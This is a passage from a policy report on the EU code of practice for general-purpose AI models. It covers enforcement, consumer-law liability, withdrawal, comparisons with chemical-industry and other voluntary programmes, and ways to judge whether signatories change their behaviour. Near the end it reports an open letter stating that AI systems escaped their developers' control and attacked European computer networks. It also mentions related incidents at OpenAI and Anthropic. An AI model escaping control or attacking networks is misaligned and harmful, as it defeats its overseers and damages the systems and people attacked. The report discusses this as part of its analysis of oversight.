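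For example, a start-up with 40 employees might ask whether the four responsibilities listed in Measure 8.1 require four departments. Proportionality supports letting one senior employee hold more than one role. But if the person who decides how to handle a risk also checks whether that decision was sound, the check is worth little, so *effet utile* counts against combining those two roles. The company could reasonably merge some roles and keep assurance separate.

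The report covers Measures 8.2 and 8.3 in less depth, so companies have less help with what counts as enough resources or a healthy risk culture. It is unclear whether a legal analysis of this kind qualifies as the AI Office guidance that signatories must follow when they interpret the chapter, but a careful company will probably treat it that way. Companies that built their risk structures in 2025 may now have to adjust them.

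### What follows a breach

The Commission would fine a signatory for infringing the Act, usually Article 53 or 55, and not for breaking the code itself. Some lapses breach only one of the two:

| Lapse | Does it depart from the code? | Does it infringe the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A first report on a serious incident arrives two months late | Yes, from Commitment 9 | Very probably, since Article 55 requires reports without undue delay |
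| The executive who monitors risk also runs product development | Yes, from Measure 8.1 | Only if the company's risk assessment or safeguards are inadequate |
| Rights holders can't get automatic notifications about crawlers | Yes, from Measure 1.3 on copyright | Probably not, if the copyright policy is otherwise sound |
| The company publishes no summary of its training data | No, because the code doesn't cover it | Yes, of Article 53 |

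In the first three cases, the company can no longer use the code as evidence on that point and has to show compliance in some other way. The AI Office would probably begin by asking for an explanation. The European Commission's FAQ describes no procedure for expelling a company that ignores its commitments, so a persistent offender could stay on the public list.

Signatories are easier to fault than other companies because they have stated publicly what they will do. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of a draft from early 2025, warned that some developers might not sign for this reason, expecting officials to act first against companies that had broken their promises. It suggested that the Commission rule out enforcing commitments that go beyond the Act. The Commission has given no such guarantee, but the limits on its power to fine give signatories much of the same protection.

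### Liability for a broken public promise

Companies that advertise their signature may also break consumer law if they don't keep to the code. Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies when a company tells consumers it follows a code of conduct and then breaks one of the code's commitments. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a subscription. According to the early 2025 analysis, the directive helped overcome European doubts about self-regulation because it put some legal force behind companies' promises.

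The directive probably covers the code for AI models. It defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that national law does not impose and that governs the behaviour of traders who agree to follow it. The definition is not limited to codes written by industry, though lawmakers in 2005 may have had mainly those in mind.

Proving a case would be much harder. The broken commitment must be firm and verifiable, so a deadline for incident reports would qualify but a promise to promote a healthy risk culture would not. The company's claim about the code must also appear in a communication connected with selling to consumers. In July 2025 OpenAI announced its decision to sign the code and "use it to demonstrate compliance", but it did so in a post about regulation, which a court might not regard as marketing. The same sentence on ChatGPT's subscription page would be riskier. Even then,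 a claimant would have to show that an average consumer was likely to choose a chatbot partly because of its developer's commitments on systemic risk, and few consumers have heard of the code. Businesses are more likely to care about it, but the directive does not protect them.

A false claim to have signed is easier to challenge because the directive bans it outright, with no need to show any effect on consumers. A company that withdrew from the code but left the word "signatory" on its website could break this rule without noticing.

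In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The FTC has already used this power over promises connected with European rules. In 2011 it accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from the EU, and Google settled.

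That precedent shows US authorities can use American law against a company that breaks a promise to follow a European framework. But the US government negotiated Safe Harbor and intended the FTC to enforce it, whereas it opposed the AI code. Federal action over the code therefore seems unlikely for now, although state authorities can bring cases under their own consumer laws.

California's SB 53 is a more immediate risk for large developers. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish under that law and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that uses the same framework in California and the EU could therefore pay a penalty in California for departing from it, even if the Commission found no infringement of the AI Act.

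### Updates and withdrawal

The first review of the code is due by July 2027 if the AI Office's two-year limit for reviewing it runs from publication. The European Commission will share any new text with signatories and invite them to sign it, so an update does not bind a company that signed only the old version.

The FAQ does not explain what happens to a signatory that declines the update. The Commission's 2025 adequacy assessment covered the original text, so a company that stayed with that text could argue that the assessment still stood. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had revised the code because the old measures no longer worked. For a time, companies on the same list might be following different versions, and a customer would need to ask which one a supplier had signed.

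A signatory's workload can also grow without an update to the code. The AI Office can change how companies should read a measure by issuing guidance, which needs no signatures. The Safety and Security chapter requires each framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that rises as testing methods improve. A company that signed in 2025 and changed nothing might therefore no longer be following the code by 2027.

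Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the FAQ mentions no notice period or penalty. A company that leaves must then prove its compliance by alternative means, so it should prepare to do so before withdrawing. Its earlier records remain useful as evidence of what it did while following the code. Withdrawal doesn't end an investigation or excuse a past infringement.

Signing is less risky for a company because it is free to leave the code, but that freedom also means others can rely less on its signature. A hospital that buys a five-year service because the supplier has signed the code has no assurance that the supplier will still be a signatory in the second year. The hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to follow the relevant chapters for the whole term and to give several months' notice before withdrawing from the code. It could then enforce those terms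 itself, whatever the Commission decided to do.

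## Judging whether signatures change what companies do

A customer who finds a supplier on the Commission's list of signatories may want to know whether the supplier acts differently because it signed. Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't show this, because the two groups may have differed before anyone signed. A company that already tests its models thoroughly gives up little by signing, so careful companies may be more likely to sign. Companies with a poor reputation may also sign to try to repair it.

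Suppose the companies that later signed used to hire outside testers for 60% of their new models, and the other companies did so for 30%. Two years after the code, the figures are 80% and 50%. Signatories are 30 percentage points ahead, which looks like a success. But they were 30 points ahead at the start, and both groups have improved by 20 points:

(80% − 60%) − (50% − 30%) = 0

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It isolates the effect of signing only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Researchers have used this and similar methods on voluntary programmes in older industries, where they have many companies and years of data, and have mostly found disappointing effects.

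### What chemical companies did after joining

The American chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

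A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic releases that facilities must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. It then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that level. Without this adjustment, members would have looked like heavy polluters simply because they were large.

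Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is weak, because the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members. Still, none of the models showed that membership helped.

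The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. The association could therefore have pointed to large reductions by its members and credited Responsible Care, even though non-members were improving at least as fast. The industry's progress sped up after 1990 mainly because non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. The AI code could have a similar effect, since the Commission has warned companies that don't adhere to it to expect more questions.

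The study also describes how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once they all adopt the same code, good and bad performers look alike, and a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it was careful. The Commission's list has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a company that follows every measure from one that follows few.

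### Early and late joiners

Companies may also join the same programme for different reasons at different times. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran from 1995 to 2000. Electricity companies hoped to show that they could cut greenhouse gases without new laws. Each set its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department did not penalise missed commitments, and companies could leave at any time.

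Of the 132 companies in the sample, 62 joined at the official launch in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. The researchers estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or not at all, based on factors such as its size, its visibility and the political pressure in its home states. They then tested whether these probabilities predicted changes in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. They did this to separate the programme's effect from earlier differences between the companies.

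Participants as a group did not cut emissions significantly more than non-participants. Early joiners did, but late joiners did not. The finding that early joiners did better is more credible than the estimate of how much better, which is hard to believe. In the paper's worked example, an average company that joined early would have cut its emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour in four years, a fall of 70%.

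Early joiners had more to lose from regulation and had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested even less than the companies that never joined. By then, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, a non-profit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

The date of a signature is less useful for judging the AI code, because almost all the large developers that signed did so within weeks of each other. But a company that signs now, after most of its competitors and with fines in force, is more like the late joiners, so its customers have more reason to ask what it has changed.

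Delmas and Montes-Sancho were also puzzled that outsiders paid so little attention to what participants did. If customers and journalists are satisfied with seeing a company's name on a list, the company has little reason to spend money on keeping its commitments.

### What more successful programmes had in common

Results from the EPA's 33/50 programme are more encouraging. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The economist Madhu Khanna re-examined the programme using records of which facilities took part, whereas earlier studies had records only of which companies did. Releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities than at others, though the difference was smaller in part of the analysis. Economists still disagree about whether the programme caused the improvement.

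33/50 was voluntary, and the EPA did not fine companies that missed the targets. But the targets were the same for every company and had deadlines, and the public could look up each company's releases, so anyone could work out whether a company was on course. Responsible Care's members reported their releases to the same public database, but their codes set no numerical target to compare those releases with.

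The American nuclear industry had stronger enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its companies set up an institute to assess how safely each ran its plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. They cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But every American nuclear operator belonged to it, so nobody could compare members with non-members.

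From 2005, Responsible Care added the outside checks that might seem to be missing from these cases, by requiring every member to obtain certification from an independent body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

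One plausible explanation is that certifiers checked whether companies had the right procedures, and a company can follow procedures without polluting less. Certifiers also can't shut down a plant, whereas the nuclear regulator could. Outside checks probably work best when they measure results and someone can act on bad ones.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King identifies three features that effective programmes tend to share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, a clear and impartial way to evaluate compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. King also credits the research on Responsible Care with helping that programme improve, though the later studies of certification give little sign that emissions or accidents fell as a result.

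| Programme | Who set the targets | Who checked | Consequence of falling short | Did members improve more than others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each company | Members, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Usually an offer of help in the early years | No |
| Climate Challenge | Each company | The Department of Energy, using companies' reports | None | Only early joiners |
| 33/50 | The EPA | Anyone, using public data | None | Yes, according to Khanna, but others disagree |
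| Nuclear institute | The industry | The institute | Possible referral to the regulator | Safety improved, but there was no comparison group |
| EU code for AI models | The code sets procedures and deadlines, and companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Weaker evidence of compliance, and a fine if the company also breaches the Act | Not yet known |

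The AI code has a regulator behind it, as the nuclear institute did, and its taskforce gives signatories a forum. The code's main weakness, which Responsible Care shares, is that companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could both keep their promises while accepting very different levels of danger.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

AI companies made public promises before the EU code existed. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, those more powerful than any then available. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

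The eight commitments covered:

- testing models for dangerous behaviour, including with outside testers
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting unreleased model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits
- researching risks to society
- using AI to address major social problems

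At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a narrower promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model.

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people described such commitments as a good first step, because governments could get them faster than legislation and see early versions of possible rules. But at the time the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through. It was easy to check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, as promised in Seoul, but it is much harder to establish whether the company follows it.

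### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all sixteen companies that had signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers considered only documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

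Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. That level of agreement is respectable, but trained researchers with the same documents still disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, mainly because the commitments were vaguely worded. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what counted as doing so.

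The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point in that category.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret for good reason might score too low. Other scores were too generous. Many companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that undermined it.

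The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. This gap resembles the pattern in Climate Challenge, but it doesn't show that early signatories tried harder. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The second group included Palantir and Salesforce, which are better known for business software than for frontier models.

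The study had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that had not signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. It recommends that commitments specify what evidence would satisfy them, apply to companies for which they make sense, and require each company to report publicly what it has done, ideally including what it would not have done without them. These changes would make the effect of commitments easier to judge in future.

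The EU code does better on the first two recommendations, because it contains deadlines and reserves its safety chapter for the most advanced models. It does less well on the third, because signatories send their most detailed reports to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary. Anyone scoring signatories in the same way would miss much of the relevant evidence.

### Signatories were already ahead

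The White House scores show why simply comparing the EU code's signatories with other companies could be misleading. Seven of the sixteen companies scored were full signatories in September 2026, but the scores cover what the companies had published by the end of 2024, more than six months before the final code appeared.

| Position on the EU code in September 2026 | Companies | Average White House score |
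|---|---|---|
| Full signatory | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | 68% |
| Not a signatory | Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 40% |

The future signatories were already 28 points ahead, so finding the same gap today would not be evidence that the code had worked. The comparison is rough, because some of the nine may have had no reason to sign a code for model providers. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 67%, the same as Amazon, so a company's refusal to sign is a poor guide to how much it discloses about safety.

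The same scores provide a baseline for particular measures in the code. The code asks for several things that few companies could publicly demonstrate at the end of 2024:

| Practice | Companies with public evidence at the end of 2024 | Related measure in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 (Anthropic) | Security against theft of the model, including by employees |
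| Sharing non-public safety information with a government | 2 of 16 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports sent to the AI Office |
| Testing for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Assessment of all four specified risks |

CSET judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice, so following it should have required visible changes from most signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI were already closer to meeting it, so their compliance would be weaker evidence that signing changed their behaviour.

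Even a clear improvement since 2024 could have several causes. The AI Act and California's SB 53 apply whether or not a company has signed, and both push companies toward practices similar to those in the code.

The most informative practices are therefore those that the code includes but the two laws don't specifically require. Examples include keeping the executive who monitors risk separate from product development, giving independent evaluators access to a model, and letting rights holders receive automatic updates about web crawlers. If signatories adopted these practices and similar companies outside the code did not, signing would be a likely reason. xAI offers another test because it signed only the safety chapter. If its safety practices improved much more than its handling of copyright, that would suggest the commitment made a difference, though xAI's own priorities could also explain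 it.

There are so few large developers that a statistical study of the code is unlikely to be as strong as the research on chemical plants. Anyone judging a signatory will have to rely mostly on detailed evidence about that company.

### Companies' own declarations

Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. That complaint prompted an open letter in November 2026 urging the EU to verify providers' claims. According to Uuk, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed the letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government.

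The letter argued that the risk had grown sharply during the year, as new models gained dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems escaped their developers' control and attacked European computer networks. It called on the Commission to follow its requests for information with stronger measures where necessary, such as running its own evaluations, imposing fines or removing models from the market. It also supported a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

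The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly. In early October, before the letter appeared, its technology chief Henna Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, Uuk reported. Her remarks were general and did not address how officials would verify what companies tell them. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, which partly meets the letter's first demand, but the answers are also declarations by the companies.

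The complaint is largely justified. As Martino Lena points out, a Model Report may describe a test accurately and still give a false impression, because the company doesn't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. These teams could see how companies make such choices, but they would need enough independence and expertise to challenge them.

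The AI Office doesn't have to check everything to make false or careless claims risky. Suppose a Model Report contains 20 test results, and two of them badly understate what the model can do. If officials choose five results at random and repeat those tests, the chance that they include at least one of the two is about 45%:

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) ≈ 0.45

If officials repeat ten tests, the chance rises to about 76%. Repeating a test will expose the problem only if they use better methods than the company did, so the office would need skilled staff or outside experts. But a company that can't predict which results officials will check has a reason to take care over all of them.

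Claims about computing power are harder to check in this way, because officials can't repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of euros. They could instead compare the company's figure with its hardware records, the length of the run and the size of the model. A large discrepancy would give officials a specific question to ask, though it would not prove that the company had lied.

### Signs of a meaningful signature

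Different people can get different evidence. The AI Office can demand internal documents, and a business customer can make disclosure a condition of a contract, but a citizen usually has to rely on what companies, regulators and journalists publish. For all of them, the best evidence is dated, would be hard to produce just for show, and comes at least partly from someone outside the company.

Some familiar evidence is weak by these standards. A place on the Commission's list shows only that a company signed. Enforcement began so recently that the absence of a fine shows little. A long safety document may reflect skilled writing more than what the company does about safety.

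These signs are more useful:

- The company has published a safety framework that can constrain it. A useful framework names the people responsible for risk, defines the level of risk at which the company would delay or cancel a release, and lists what has changed since the last version. If a company raises its limits shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded them, it should have a convincing explanation.

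- The company finishes its safety report before it releases the model. Torchio and Goodger consider the code's deadline for the full report, the time of release, too late for officials to act on newly discovered dangers. A company that shares interim results earlier is doing more than it promised. Members of the public can compare the release date with the date on the published summary.

- Outside evaluators have tested the model and can speak freely. The company should name them and explain what access they had, how long they had it and whether they could publish criticism. The code makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply, so a signatory that relies on this for every release deserves closer questioning.

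- The company reports incidents promptly. The AI Office can compare the date of a report with the date on which staff first noticed the problem. Outsiders can check whether the company disclosed an incident itself or only confirmed it after a journalist or victim had done so. A company that reports several incidents may be more trustworthy than one that reports none, because it is evidently looking for them.

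- The company changes its practices after regulators ask questions. After incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, a good answer would identify a specific change, such as a testing environment with no connection to the internet, and give the date it took effect and evidence that it works. If a similar incident happens again, the change was probably inadequate, however well the company described it.
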